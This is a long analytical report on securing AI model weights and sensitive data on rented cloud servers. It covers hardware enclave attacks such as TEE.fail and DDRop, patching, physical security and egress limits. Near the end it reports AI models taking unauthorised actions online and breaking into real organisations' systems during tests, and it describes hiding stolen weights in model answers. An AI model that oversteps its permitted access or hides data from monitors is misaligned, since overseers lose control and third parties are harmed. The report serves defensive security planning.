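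The record can also be read more favourably, because researchers usually told the manufacturer first and repairs often came well before publication. AMD released firmware fixes for Fabricked in November and December 2025, and the researchers disclosed the attack in April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. Patches for StackWarp were available about six months before its publication. An ordinary virtual machine is also less secure, since the host can read its memory without any attack. In a case like the KVM flaw on DigitalOcean's server, an intruder who can read host memory gets an ordinary customer's data immediately, but needs a second, harder attack to get anything useful from a confidential virtual machine.

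How well the barrier holds depends on the attacker. A curious administrator, or a criminal who has broken into one server, probably doesn't know of any unpublished flaws in AMD's firmware, so an up-to-date enclave is a serious obstacle to both. Small university teams have found a new way in every few months, so the developer should assume that a well-funded state could find one too and keep it secret. A hostile data-centre company has a further advantage because it decides when to update the server.

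### Patches and minimum versions

A firmware fix passes through several companies before it reaches a rented server. AMD sends the new firmware to the server's manufacturer, which builds it into a BIOS update. MiTAC Computing's *Security Center* lists the BIOS versions that contain each fix for its servers. The data-centre company then has to install the update and restart the machine. Because the developer is relying on the company that the enclave is meant to keep out, it should use attestation to check that the fix is in place.

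AMD's attestation reports contain version numbers that rise with security updates. For Fabricked, AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* gives the lowest number that a relying party should accept, in hexadecimal notation:

| AMD server processors | Firmware released to server makers | Minimum SNP version in the report |
|---|---|---|
| EPYC 7003 (Zen 3) | 2 December 2025 | 0x1D, plus mitigation bit 4 |
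| EPYC 8004 and 9004 (Zen 4) | 15 December 2025 | 0x1C |
| EPYC 9005 (Zen 5) | 26 November 2025 | 0x5 |

AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* shows that the same firmware packages also fix Staleus on Zen 4 and Zen 5. These minimum firmware versions matter for GPU servers too. For example, the H100 server that Gu and colleagues tested has EPYC 9634 processors, from the 9004 series.

The numbers in the table predate the fixes for BreakFAST, Skyfall and Mior, so a developer that set its policy in early 2026 and has not updated it would still accept a vulnerable server. AMD (2026) lists new values beside the fixes in its May bulletin. The relying party has to raise its minimum after every such bulletin.

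This check should work even against an attack that forges reports. Mior faked the measurement of the virtual machine's software, but AMD derives the signing key partly from the firmware version, so a server with old firmware should be unable to sign as though it had the new version. Checking the minimum version therefore matters more than checking the software measurement, because a vulnerable server can report any measurement the attacker wants.

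Severity scores are a poor guide to which updates are urgent. SecurityWeek's *RMPocalypse* gives the flaw of that name a score of 6.0 out of 10, and AMD rated Staleus medium and StackWarp low. The standard scoring method lowers the score when an attacker needs high privileges on the machine. That makes sense for most software, but a confidential virtual machine is meant to protect against attackers who have those privileges. A data-centre company that promptly installs only "critical" updates could leave the developer exposed for months.

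The developer also has to decide how quickly to enforce a new minimum. If it enforces the minimum before the data-centre company has updated the server, the key service will reject the server at its next restart and the model will go offline. If it waits, the weights remain exposed to a published attack. Because the developer cannot recall stolen weights the way it can replace a stolen session key, it should accept the interruption for its most valuable models or move them to a server that already has the update.

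The developer must make some repairs itself. The fix for Heckler is in the Linux kernel inside the virtual machine, so the developer has to rebuild its image and put the new hash in its policy. It must also remove the old hash, or the host could start the vulnerable image and still receive the key. StackWarp involves hyperthreading, which is a setting on the host. In idw's *StackWarp* (2026), one of the researchers advises operators to check whether hyperthreading is on and to plan to turn it off temporarily for virtual machines with especially high integrity requirements.

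## What can an attacker with physical access do?

An attacker who can open a server's case and controls its software can defeat current confidential virtual machines with equipment costing $50 to $1,000. Researchers published four such attacks between September 2025 and September 2026, all of which place an interposer between the processor and a memory module. None of them touches the GPU, since defeating the virtual machine's protection is enough, as it is in the software-only breaks.

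### Equal contents, equal ciphertext

TDX and SEV-SNP encrypt main memory in 16-byte blocks. Both share the weakness that Heracles exploited on AMD's processors: under one key, the same contents at the same address always give the same ciphertext. Cryptographers call such encryption deterministic. Suppose a program on the rented server writes each patient's test result to the same address, one after another. An attacker watching the wires sees only the last column of this table (shortened to two bytes):

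| Patient | Result | Ciphertext |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Negative | 3F A9 |
| 2 | Negative | 3F A9 |
| 3 | Positive | C2 07 |
| 4 | Negative | 3F A9 |

The attacker can tell at once that patient 3's result differs from the others. If the attacker learns patient 1's result some other way, they can work out the rest.

An attacker can recognise a block's contents from its ciphertext only when the block can hold few different values. A block of weights might contain eight 16-bit numbers, and the same eight rarely recur, so an attacker could not read a model off the wires this way. Cryptographic keys are a better target. A program that signs a message works through its secret key a few bits at a time and fetches an entry from a small table for each group of bits. An attacker who can recognise the entries by their ciphertext learns the key. Constant-time code, which AMD recommends as a defence against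 side channels, does not prevent this because the leak comes from the data, not the timing.

### Old contents that still decrypt

The second weakness is a lack of freshness, which means the processor cannot tell whether the data it reads are the latest version. Suppose a protected setting says "open" and its ciphertext is 8B 14. Trusted software changes the setting to "closed", which should replace the ciphertext with E0 5D. If the attacker stops that write, or puts 8B 14 back afterwards, the processor decrypts the old block with the right key at the right address and reads "open". *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) compares such memory to a locked notebook with no page numbers or dates.

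The encrypted link between the virtual machine and the GPU has neither weakness, because both ends count their messages. Memory encryption could similarly combine a block's address *a* with a version number *v* to turn the data *P* into ciphertext *C* under the key *K*:

*C = P ⊕ AES_K(a ‖ v)*

The number would rise with every write, so writing the same data twice would produce different ciphertext. But a program can read memory in any order, so the processor would need the current number for every block. *Secure Scattered Memory* (2024), a research design, describes an 8-byte number for each 64 bytes of data. A terabyte of memory would therefore need 125 gigabytes of version numbers, far more than a processor chip can hold.

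The version numbers therefore have to be stored in main memory too, where an attacker could restore an old number along with the old data. To prevent this, the processor needs an integrity tree. It computes check values over groups of version numbers, then over groups of those check values, and so on up to a single root that it keeps on the chip. *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (2026) explains that the processor may have to fetch several levels of the tree from memory to verify one block.

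Intel's first enclaves, which were small, had such a tree. They used SGX, an older technology that protects a single program rather than a virtual machine. According to Johnson, Makaram and colleagues (2025), in *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms*, each additional level of the tree multiplies the memory it can cover by eight. Intel wanted to increase the protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte, a factor of about 2,000, which would have taken four more levels. Intel removed the tree instead, leaving only a small delay for encryption on each memory access.

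Johnson and colleagues at Intel disclosed the new design's weaknesses in a paper that Intel first published in March 2021. A table in the paper states that the design does not protect the integrity or freshness of memory against hardware attacks, and that it protects confidentiality only if the attacker sees the ciphertext once, rather than repeatedly as the data change. These weaknesses were public for four years before anyone demonstrated how cheaply an attacker could exploit them.

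### WireTap and Battering RAM

All four attacks assume that the attacker controls the host's software as well as having access to the hardware.

| Attack | Memory | Targets | Cost of equipment | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (September 2025) | DDR4 | Intel SGX | Under $1,000 | Stolen attestation keys |
| Battering RAM (September 2025) | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | About $50 | Corrupted or replayed memory |
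| TEE.fail (October 2025) | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 | Stolen attestation and signing keys |
| DDRop (September 2026) | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | $159 | Forged TDX measurements, access to other virtual machines |

WireTap is a passive attack that exploits deterministic encryption to recover the key an SGX server uses to sign its attestation reports. The researchers say anyone with that key can pose as genuine SGX hardware while running code without SGX's protection (The Hacker News, 2025). An engineer at the blockchain company Ritual writes in *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* that the attack takes under 45 minutes. The WireTap team used a forged report to join a test version of Secret Network, a blockchain that keeps its users' data private, and received the secret seed that its nodes share.

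Battering RAM actively interferes with memory using an interposer that behaves normally while the server starts and therefore passes the start-up checks. The interposer later redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls, letting the attacker corrupt the encrypted memory or replay old contents. The researchers put the interposer's price at $50 (The Hacker News, 2025).

Both attacks needed DDR4 memory. TDX runs on servers with the newer DDR5, so neither attack worked on the Intel machines a developer would now rent with an H100 or a B200.

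### TEE.fail and the borrowed GPU report

Earlier work had put the cost of tapping server memory at about $170,000. In October 2025, *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) showed that it could be done for under $1,000 with second-hand equipment, on DDR5 servers from both Intel and AMD.

On Intel's processors, Chuang and colleagues extracted the key that certifies a server's attestation keys. The server was fully updated, and Intel's service gave it the highest trust status. With that key, they could sign any SGX or TDX report on any computer, without an enclave. TDX was as exposed as SGX because an SGX enclave handles this key for both.

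On AMD's Zen 5 processors, the team took signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, while it ran inside a confidential virtual machine. Ciphertext hiding was on, but it only stops the hypervisor from reading the ciphertext, and an interposer reads it from the wires. *TEE Anchor* lists only Intel's SGX and TDX as keeping their attestation keys in main memory, so the attack can steal attestation keys only from Intel systems.

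The team then presented an NVIDIA GPU attestation report from a different computer as their own, and it passed. They did this with two applications, a programming notebook and a chat interface for a language model, both running without any hardware protection.

NVIDIA's keys remained secure. The report came from a real GPU, but the link between that GPU and the virtual machine failed. The CPU's report is supposed to bind the two, but a forged one can contain whatever value the relying party expects. The hospital's chat service would pass both checks while the attacker read every patient note. The consequences could be worse for the developer, because its key service might send the weights' decryption key to an ordinary computer.

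The attacker also doesn't need physical access to the server that the developer rents. If the attacker can divert the connection and the developer accepts reports from any genuine Intel processor, a key from any vulnerable machine, including one the attacker bought, is enough.

### DDRop

DDRop runs with the memory at full speed, whereas TEE.fail had to slow the memory so its old laboratory equipment could keep up, and an operator might notice the slowdown. The parts for DDRop cost $159 per device when made in batches of ten, not counting labour or research. De Meulemeester and colleagues, from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google, say an attacker needs one brief visit to install the device. After that, the attack runs entirely in software, from a host whose hypervisor and BIOS the attacker controls.

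The device drops selected writes to memory, so the processor keeps reading old data. On TDX, trusted firmware keeps an encrypted table for each virtual machine, listing the memory that machine may use. The firmware clears each new table before use, but if the device drops those writes, the table keeps contents that the attacker prepared. The attacker's own virtual machine can then reach any address in the server's memory.

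De Meulemeester and colleagues used this in two ways:

- They switched a victim's virtual machine into debug mode, copied its memory in readable form and restored the original setting. Each attempt had a 50 percent chance of working, and the victim's attestation status did not change.
- They overwrote the launch measurement of a virtual machine they had started themselves, replacing it with that of a legitimate program. The processor then signed a report describing the legitimate program.

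The first result depends on TDX's default memory mode, which The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) calls logical integrity. A stronger optional mode, cryptographic integrity, prevents one virtual machine from tampering with another that has a different key, but it does not prevent the second result, because the attacker's virtual machine and its stored measurement share a key. The developer should ask for the stronger mode but not rely on it to keep its weights from a rogue program. On AMD's processors, DDRop can interfere with protected virtual machines, but the team reports forged attestation only for TDX.

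### Outside the threat model

The manufacturers do not dispute the results. Intel says in its security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) that it still considers physical attacks of this kind out of scope. AMD gives the same reason for planning no mitigations in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Intel has also told Chuang and colleagues that it cannot fix the memory encryption with a microcode update. These flaws will therefore last as long as the hardware, unlike most of the software-only breaks.

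Researchers reply that confidential computing is supposed to protect data from the cloud provider, whose staff have physical access. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, calls this "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". Rob Stubbs, a reader of Schneier's blog, disagreed, writing that enclaves mainly protect against malicious software on the same machine and that a processor can hardly defend a whole server against physical attack. That would take the anti-tamper mechanisms of a hardware security module, a sealed device that protects cryptographic keys.

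Intel and AMD have the stronger case about what their technical papers promised, but the critics are right that suppliers describe the product misleadingly. A customer who is told that the provider cannot read its data will reasonably assume that the provider's technicians can't either. NVIDIA adds to the confusion because it promises protection against an interposer on the PCIe link, while its GPU depends on a CPU whose manufacturer does not promise protection against an interposer on the memory.

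The Ritual engineer quotes a third view, from Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google before moving to Apple. She thinks it is a mistake to remove the host from the trust boundary altogether, because no security layer has ever been unbreakable. She considers the technology useful because it makes it too expensive to force a provider to disclose customers' data.

### Who can open the case?

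De Meulemeester and colleagues name three groups of attackers with physical access: insiders such as technicians and contractors, people who tamper with hardware on its way to the data centre, and authorities who can compel access.

A technician is the obvious person to carry out such an attack, since replacing memory modules is routine work. Large cloud companies make it difficult to install an interposer unobserved. The Ritual engineer says Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric checks, constant surveillance and six layers of physical access control, and calls an interposer attack "loud" because several people would have to know about it. KU Leuven (2025), announcing Battering RAM, said that maintenance staff could carry out the attack without leaving a trace. Both can be true, because an interposer may leave nothing in the server's logs while a camera still records the person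 installing it. But a technician who has host access, or an accomplice with it, would need only minutes to carry out the attack.

An attacker who tampers with a server in the supply chain doesn't have to get past the guards, because the server arrives with the attacker's device already inside. The attacker has to plan ahead and know which servers will run valuable work. If a company buys thousands of identical machines, the attacker is unlikely to pick the right ones unless the order names the customer.

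A state with legal power over the site can order the data-centre company to open the rack, and may forbid it to tell the customer. The Ritual engineer points to more than 11,000 national security letters that the US government issued in 2023, which come with gag orders. These letters show that secret legal demands are common, but they demand records and are not evidence that anyone has used such a demand to tap memory.

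The engineer also suspects that Intel and AMD keep copies of their processors' root keys, but calls this speculative. It is partly documented for Intel, since Johnson and colleagues write that Intel stores a copy of each processor's provisioning root key, from which it derives the key that certifies attestation. A state that obtained those copies could forge attestation reports without an interposer, but would still have to divert the developer's connection.

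The Hacker News reported in October 2025 that there was no evidence anyone had used TEE.fail outside a laboratory. This is only mildly reassuring, because an attack that leaves no trace in the logs would be hard to detect.

### Guards and seals

Because the hardware will not change soon, the main defence is to keep attackers away from it. For the rented server, this means keeping it in a locked rack with cameras, never letting anyone open the rack alone, and inspecting the memory modules on delivery and after every repair. Tamper-evident seals can reveal a brief intrusion, but only if someone independent of the technicians checks them. If a seal is broken, the developer should assume that the server's keys have leaked.

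Soldering the memory to the circuit board would remove the socket, but readers of Schneier's blog objected that a device could clip onto the chips' pins, and that an attestation report cannot readily show whether the memory is soldered. AMD sells hardware built to resist physical attack, but the tamper-resistant Versal devices it announced in November 2026 (TechPowerUp, *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*) are not the EPYC server processors that run confidential virtual machines.

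### Lists of known machines

Guards at one data centre do nothing about a forged report from a computer in someone's garage. To reject it, the relying party has to know which machine it is dealing with. Processors have a unique identifier that appears in the attestation report or its certificates, and several schemes let an organisation vouch for it:

| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Main limitation |
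|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | A cloud company registered with AMD | AMD processors only |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | Intel processors only |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | The cloud company, through a separate security component | Adds that component's own flaws and 300 to 550 milliseconds |
| Proof of Cloud | Independent witnesses who inspect the machine | Slow and costly for large fleets |
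| TEE Anchor | Any organisation | A prototype |

This comparison comes from *TEE Anchor*, which proposes the design in the last row, so it may favour that design. In it, the organisation signs a certificate containing the processor's identifier, and the relying party checks that this identifier matches the one in the attestation report. The check added about 5 milliseconds on TDX. A report forged with a key stolen from a machine the organisation hasn't certified fails the check, because Intel's certificate ties the key to that machine's processor.

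According to the Ritual engineer, Microsoft Azure signs a statement that a confidential virtual machine is running in Azure. Google Cloud didn't offer one for TDX or SEV-SNP, though it was reportedly working on it.

The developer can also keep its own list of identity certificates. The list should cover the GPUs as well as the CPUs, so that a report borrowed from another GPU fails even if the CPU's report is forged.

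A list of approved machines cannot stop an attacker who has physical access to one of them. *TEE Anchor* excludes from its threat model attackers with physical access to the organisation's own servers and hardware altered before delivery. An attacker using DDRop in the data centre would forge a measurement on a listed processor, so the identifier would still match the list. If an attacker steals a listed server's attestation key, reports forged elsewhere will also match until the organisation revokes the entry. On Intel servers, a factory reset of SGX gives the platform a new identity, which invalidates the old endorsements.

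### Better memory encryption and its price

A lasting fix requires new processors that use version numbers in their encryption and check that those numbers are current. *Secure Scattered Memory* reports replay protection with a 10 percent slowdown compared with the encryption now in use. If a commercial processor could match that figure, many customers would probably accept the slowdown for sensitive work. But the figure is a research result, and *TEE Anchor* describes waiting for a hardware fix as unrealistic in 2026.

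Software can hide repeated values in the meantime. One proposal, quoted by a reader of Schneier's blog, places a 64-bit counter beside every 64 bits of data before encryption, so that no block repeats. This doubles the memory the data takes up, which is practical for a few cryptographic keys but hardly for a terabyte of weights. It also doesn't ensure freshness, so DDRop would still work.

### What kind of site an enclave needs

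An enclave needs a site whose physical security the customer already trusts. If the server's location is unknown, even a valid attestation report from current hardware is weak evidence of security. The Ritual engineer found that, of the blockchain networks that had relied on such reports, every one that published a response to the attacks either already restricted who could join or began to do so.

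An enclave with current firmware still adds substantial protection in a well-guarded data centre, because an intruder who controls the host but knows of no unpublished flaw also needs someone with physical access to the rack. The developer should ask the data-centre company for a signed statement identifying the rented machines and a record of who has opened them. The developer should also ask for separate teams to manage the hardware and the host's software, because the DDRop and TEE.fail attacks require access to both.

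No such arrangement protects against a state that can order both teams to cooperate. A developer that considers such a state a threat should keep its weights outside that state's territory or in a building guarded by its own staff. It should also limit the number of sites that hold a readable copy of the weights, since each one gives an attacker another target.

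## What does each of the two controls leave open?

If the rented server's enclave had no flaws and nobody could tap its memory, the host could not read the weights or the patient notes. The developer could still lose both through its own software or staff. Network isolation closes some of these gaps but has others, most of them inside the data centre.

### Flaws in approved software

Anyone who takes control of the serving program can read the weights and prompts it handles. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn about bugs in the code that interprets incoming data. A user might send a malformed request that makes the program run the user's own commands inside the enclave.

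The host can exploit similar bugs by sending the serving program malformed replies. The program looks up network addresses, downloads encrypted weights and contacts the key service, and the host relays all this traffic, so it can pose as the server the program is trying to reach.

Third parties write much of the software in the enclave, including the Linux kernel and AI libraries such as PyTorch. If an attacker slips malicious code into a library before the developer builds its image, the developer will measure the poisoned image and approve its hash. The key service will then release the key that decrypts the weights. A reproducible build can expose a compromised build machine, but not a poisoned library that everyone downloads from the same place.

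Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise developers to start from an empty image, add only the libraries the program needs, and audit those. This works well for a small program that only loads a model, but a full AI service probably contains more code than its developer can audit.

Approved operations can also do harm in combination. For example, one might copy weights into a buffer, and another might send the buffer's contents to a user. Current AI chips have no protection against this, as Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) point out in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for defending AI developers against the most capable states. One remedy they suggest is to run only larger, combined GPU programs that the developer has checked for leaks, both individually and together. They expect this to make the software more complicated.

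### Insiders who control the keys

An employee who can add a hash to the key service's policy can approve a program that copies out the weights, and every attestation report will still be genuine.

An attacker may not need an enclave if the developer uses a cloud company's key service. In an example from Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the attacker takes over the developer's administrator account, finds the encrypted weights in cloud storage, and edits the policy to be able to decrypt them. A developer can avoid this by running its own key service, but building and securing one is difficult.

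Requiring a second person's approval makes one stolen account much less useful. According to a May 2025 report on its security measures, Anthropic requires employees who need access to model weights to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and their access expires automatically. The same rule could cover changes to the key policy, although two employees working together could still get around it.

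An enclave also protects only the copy of the weights inside it. RAND, a US research organisation, notes in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that a thief can take a less secure copy even if security is otherwise comprehensive. For example, a thief could take a forgotten backup. Encrypted copies need protection too, since a thief could keep one and decrypt it if the key later leaks.

### Permitted connections and ordinary answers

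An AI agent, a model that takes actions such as running commands or visiting websites, often needs an outside connection. If the agent sends patient notes to the wrong website, the enclave doesn't stop it, because the data leave through a connection the developer has allowed.

An agent can also cause harm outside the enclave. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a cybersecurity test. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers had deliberately given the model internet access and were running it without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. A firewall that allowed general internet access, as this test intended, would presumably have let the traffic through.

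A competitor can copy much of a model's ability without stealing its weights through distillation, which means sending the model many prompts and training another model on the answers. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, note that distilled models usually perform significantly worse than the original. They also cite research that recovered weights through queries alone, including the exact final layer of one model.

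RAND recommends limiting how many queries a customer can make with the same credentials. A competitor can spread its queries over many accounts, so the developer also has to look for accounts that behave alike. Neither an enclave nor a firewall can detect these accounts, because a competitor's questions arrive over the same kind of connection as the hospital's.

### Shutdowns and traffic patterns

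Because the host can still shut the enclave down, a developer that has to stay online needs a second site.

The host can also tell from the size and timing of the encrypted traffic when the hospital is busy and roughly how long the answers are. The developer could pad every answer to the same length, but padding uses bandwidth, which conflicts with a tight egress limit. RAND's measures for its highest security level include constant inference time, which hides differences in how long the model takes to answer.

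### Monitoring has to come from inside

An enclave hides an intruder's activity as well as the customer's data. The data-centre company's security staff could search an ordinary virtual machine's memory for malicious software, but not an enclave's. The enclave also disables tracing and debugging tools. Network monitoring is much less useful too, because the traffic between the hospital and the enclave is encrypted end to end.

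The developer therefore has to build logging into the software image. The logs should record at least outgoing connections and the commands that agents run. The software should send the logs promptly to a separate system, because an intruder who controls the serving program could alter logs stored beside it.

Logging opens another outgoing connection, and logs that contain full prompts would put the patient notes outside the enclave. The developer can leave the prompt text out of the logs, or send complete logs to a second enclave that has passed attestation. The key service can keep an independent record of every key release. For models that need strict control, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline until someone needs to decrypt the weights.

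### What perfect network isolation leaves open

If the server has no enclave but its network carries only the traffic the developer intends, a hostile hypervisor or an administrator can still read the weights and patient notes in memory. An egress limit slows the theft of the weights, but it hardly slows the theft of something as small as a patient note or an encryption key.

In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, Thiergart (2025) says that a company's algorithmic secrets may amount to a couple of lines of code, which an employee could memorise.

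Attackers may also get in through the servers' management controllers. These often have their own network, so a firewall on the main network may not cover them. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) warns that a compromise of these controllers can spread across a whole cluster. It recommends isolating the management network and protecting it as one of the most sensitive parts of the data centre.

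Removable media bypass the network. Someone who can attach a pocket-sized terabyte drive to the server does not have to wait for a slow connection. Even very strict designs depend on such media. Thiergart and colleagues would keep the weights in air-gapped zones with a physical limit on outgoing bandwidth, and would require encrypted physical media for larger transfers. (They call the zones "Weight Enclaves", but these are parts of a network, not GPU enclaves.) Staff therefore need a procedure for moving the media, which an insider may be able to abuse.

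Hardware can arrive already compromised, and a firewall at the network's edge does not inspect the inside of a new server. Thiergart and colleagues call for physical inspection and tests for counterfeit parts. They also recommend screening incoming data, because training data can contain material designed to corrupt a model. They concede, however, that current screening methods are not good enough against sophisticated attackers.

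### Why training clusters are hard to segment

Network engineers call traffic into and out of a data centre north-south, and traffic between machines inside it east-west. Traditional defences concentrate on north-south traffic, but training a large model produces an enormous amount of east-west traffic. The Foundation for American Innovation says this makes segmentation less useful, along with inline inspection, which reads traffic as it crosses the network and blocks anything suspicious.

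Segmentation works best when most machines have no reason to communicate. In a training cluster, many GPUs have to exchange updates constantly, and a firewall between them would slow training. An operator can still separate the cluster from the office network, but an intruder who takes over one machine in the cluster may be able to reach many others.

Inspection works best when a large transfer looks unusual. During training, GPUs may exchange a full set of parameter updates at every step. For a model with a trillion parameters and two bytes per update, each set is two terabytes, so a stolen copy of the weights would not stand out by its size. An attacker could collect the copy at full speed inside the cluster, and the egress limit would apply only when the copy left the cluster.

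During training, the operator saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, so that training can resume after a failure. These copies are portable, which makes theft even easier. The Foundation for American Innovation says existing standards do not cover their protection well enough and recommends strict access controls on the storage that holds them. An operator that suspects a theft also has a reason to hesitate before stopping a large training run, because doing so wastes expensive computing time.

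### How long does it take to copy a terabyte?

An egress limit works by making theft slow enough for someone to notice and stop it. The minimum time is the size of the data divided by the permitted rate:

*t = 8S / R*

Here *S* is the size in bytes, *R* is the rate in bits per second, and the 8 converts bytes to bits. The table applies the formula to the theft of the terabyte of weights in a trillion-parameter model and to smaller thefts.

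| What the thief takes | Size | At 1 Gbit/s | At 10 Mbit/s | At 1 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the weights | 1 TB | 2.2 hours | 9.3 days | 93 days |
| Weights compressed to 1 bit per parameter | 125 GB | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 11.6 days |
| Weights compressed to 0.16 bits per parameter | 20 GB | 2.7 minutes | 4.4 hours | 1.9 days |
| A small adapter | 3.9 GB | 31 seconds | 52 minutes | 8.7 hours |

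The compressed sizes come from claims by Brown and colleagues that a thief could shrink a model 16 to 100 times. A thief can compress a model more than a company would because the thief can repair a damaged copy later with more training, while the company needs its copy to run efficiently straight away. The ratios assume a model stored at 16 bits per parameter. The trillion-parameter model in the table already uses 8, so its file would shrink only 8 to 50 times.

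The evidence is much better for the lower ratio. Brown and colleagues compressed a 1.5-billion-parameter model to 1.15 bits per parameter, then trained it on a billion tokens to repair it. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell only from 56.5 to 54.9. The score of a 7-billion-parameter model compressed to about 1.5 bits per parameter fell further, from 70.5 to 48.5, though it had only 50 million tokens of repair training.

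For the most extreme compression ratios on large models, Brown and colleagues measured how closely the compressed weights matched the originals but did not fully test whether the models still worked. The developer should plan for the 125-gigabyte theft and treat the 20-gigabyte one as possible but unproven.

Stealing a tenth of a model's weights would take a tenth as long, or 9.3 days at 1 megabit per second. Brown and colleagues assume that an incomplete copy is worth far less. This is reasonable for an arbitrary tenth, because a model cannot run properly with most of its weights missing.

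An adapter is an exception. It is a small set of extra weights that customises an existing model. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, use a common type called LoRA, which represents the change to a table of weights as the product of two much narrower tables:

*ΔW = BA*

If *W* is a *d* × *k* matrix, *B* is *d* × *r* and *A* is *r* × *k*, so the adapter needs *r(d + k)* numbers instead of *dk*. For an 8,192 × 8,192 matrix and an *r* of 16, that is 262,144 numbers instead of 67 million, or 1/256 as many. The last row of the table applies this ratio to the whole terabyte. If the developer's product is an adapter for a publicly available model, the thief needs to steal only the adapter.

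The limit also has to apply to the combined traffic of all the servers. If 100 servers hold the same weights and each may send 1 megabit per second, a thief who controls them all can take a different hundredth of the weights from each and finish in 22 hours instead of 93 days.

An output limit set in software fails if an intruder takes over the machine that enforces it. RAND therefore recommends enforcing output limits in hardware for models that need protection from leading state-sponsored groups.

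### Limits for a service with many users

The developer cannot set the limit below what its users need. A rate of 1 megabit per second allows 10.8 gigabytes a day. Dividing this by Brown and colleagues' estimates of what an average user receives shows how many people such a limit could serve:

| What each user receives per day | Data per user | Users served at 1 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 30 KB | 360,000 |
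| Text and one image | 1.5 MB | 7,100 |
| Text, one image and 30 minutes of speech | 30 MB | 360 |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 1.2 GB | 9 |

A real service would need a higher limit, because usage varies over the day and encryption adds some data. An agent that writes code for hours also produces far more than ten pages.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) reports that large providers often move hundreds of gigabytes a day through their data centres. A service that sends out a terabyte a day needs an average of 93 megabits per second. Under a limit set at that rate, a thief could take a terabyte of weights in one day, but only by using the entire allowance, and users would notice that their answers had stopped.

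A more patient thief could hide the weights in genuine answers, a technique called steganography. For example, the compromised server could choose between two equally suitable words to signal a 0 or a 1, and the thief would collect the answers through ordinary customer accounts. Brown and colleagues estimate the number of days this takes:

*T = Mc / (ENs)*

*M* is the model's size in bits, and *c* is the fraction that remains after compression. *E* is the number of bits each account receives per day, *N* is the number of accounts the thief controls, and *s* is the share of the output that can carry hidden data.

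In one example, the model has 1.8 trillion parameters of 16 bits each, the thief controls 200,000 accounts, and a tenth of the output can carry hidden data. With text alone, the theft takes 6,000 days without compression and 188 days if the thief compresses the weights by a factor of 32. If each account also receives one image a day, the theft takes 118 days without compression and less than 4 days with it.

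The chance of finishing undetected is *(1 − p)^T*, where *p* is the chance of detection on any one day and *T* is the number of days the theft takes. Brown and colleagues assume that *p* is 0.1 percent, which gives the text-only theft about a 0.2 percent chance of success without compression and an 83 percent chance with it. These results depend heavily on *p*, which they say varies greatly with the situation.

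A developer can tighten the limit by compressing its answers. Text compresses well because a language model can predict much of it. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues reduced chat text to about 9 percent of its original size with a model adapted to the topic. A gateway outside the restricted zone would turn the compressed answers back into text. The developer could then cut the limit to roughly a tenth, and a theft would take about ten times as long.

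They also tried a far stricter design in which a strong model sends only ten yes-or-no answers to a weaker model outside the zone. On problems that only the stronger models could solve, the weaker model corrected 7 to 72 percent of its wrong answers, depending on the test. But the strong model could see the correct solutions during these tests, and the weaker model often improved nearly as much by asking itself questions. The method is far from able to replace ordinary chat.

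Another approach is to check the answers for hidden data. A language model picks each token partly at random, but the random numbers come from a seed, so a second server with the same model and seed can largely predict the answer. Small calculation differences between machines still cause some variation. Hiding data requires changing tokens, and the check can detect changes larger than the normal variation. In tests on a 30-billion-parameter model, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues cut the information a thief could hide to less than 0.5 percent of the traffic. That would extend the one-day theft to more than 200 days.

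The checking server has to see the prompts and answers, so the developer would also have to run that server in an enclave to keep the patient notes private. The check does not cover a model that reveals its own weights as part of its normal behaviour.

The experts RAND interviewed disagreed strongly about limiting output. Some considered it very useful and compatible with normal service, while others thought it ineffective and severely harmful to legitimate users. They may have disagreed partly because a limit that suits a text service with a few hundred thousand users would be far too low for a video service. Anthropic called its own controls preliminary in May 2025. It expected to lower the limits over time until an attacker would find it very difficult to take the weights before being detected, and said it might eventually have to move the weights to air-gapped networks.

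### Closed tests with an open connection

Isolation also fails if someone sets it up incorrectly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during capture-the-flag exercises. The task was to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

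Anthropic had reported the first three incidents in July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes them to a misunderstanding between the company and Irregular, the firm whose test environment it was using. Neither company noticed the open connection for months. The earliest known incident was in January 2026, and Anthropic began its search in late July, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test environment.

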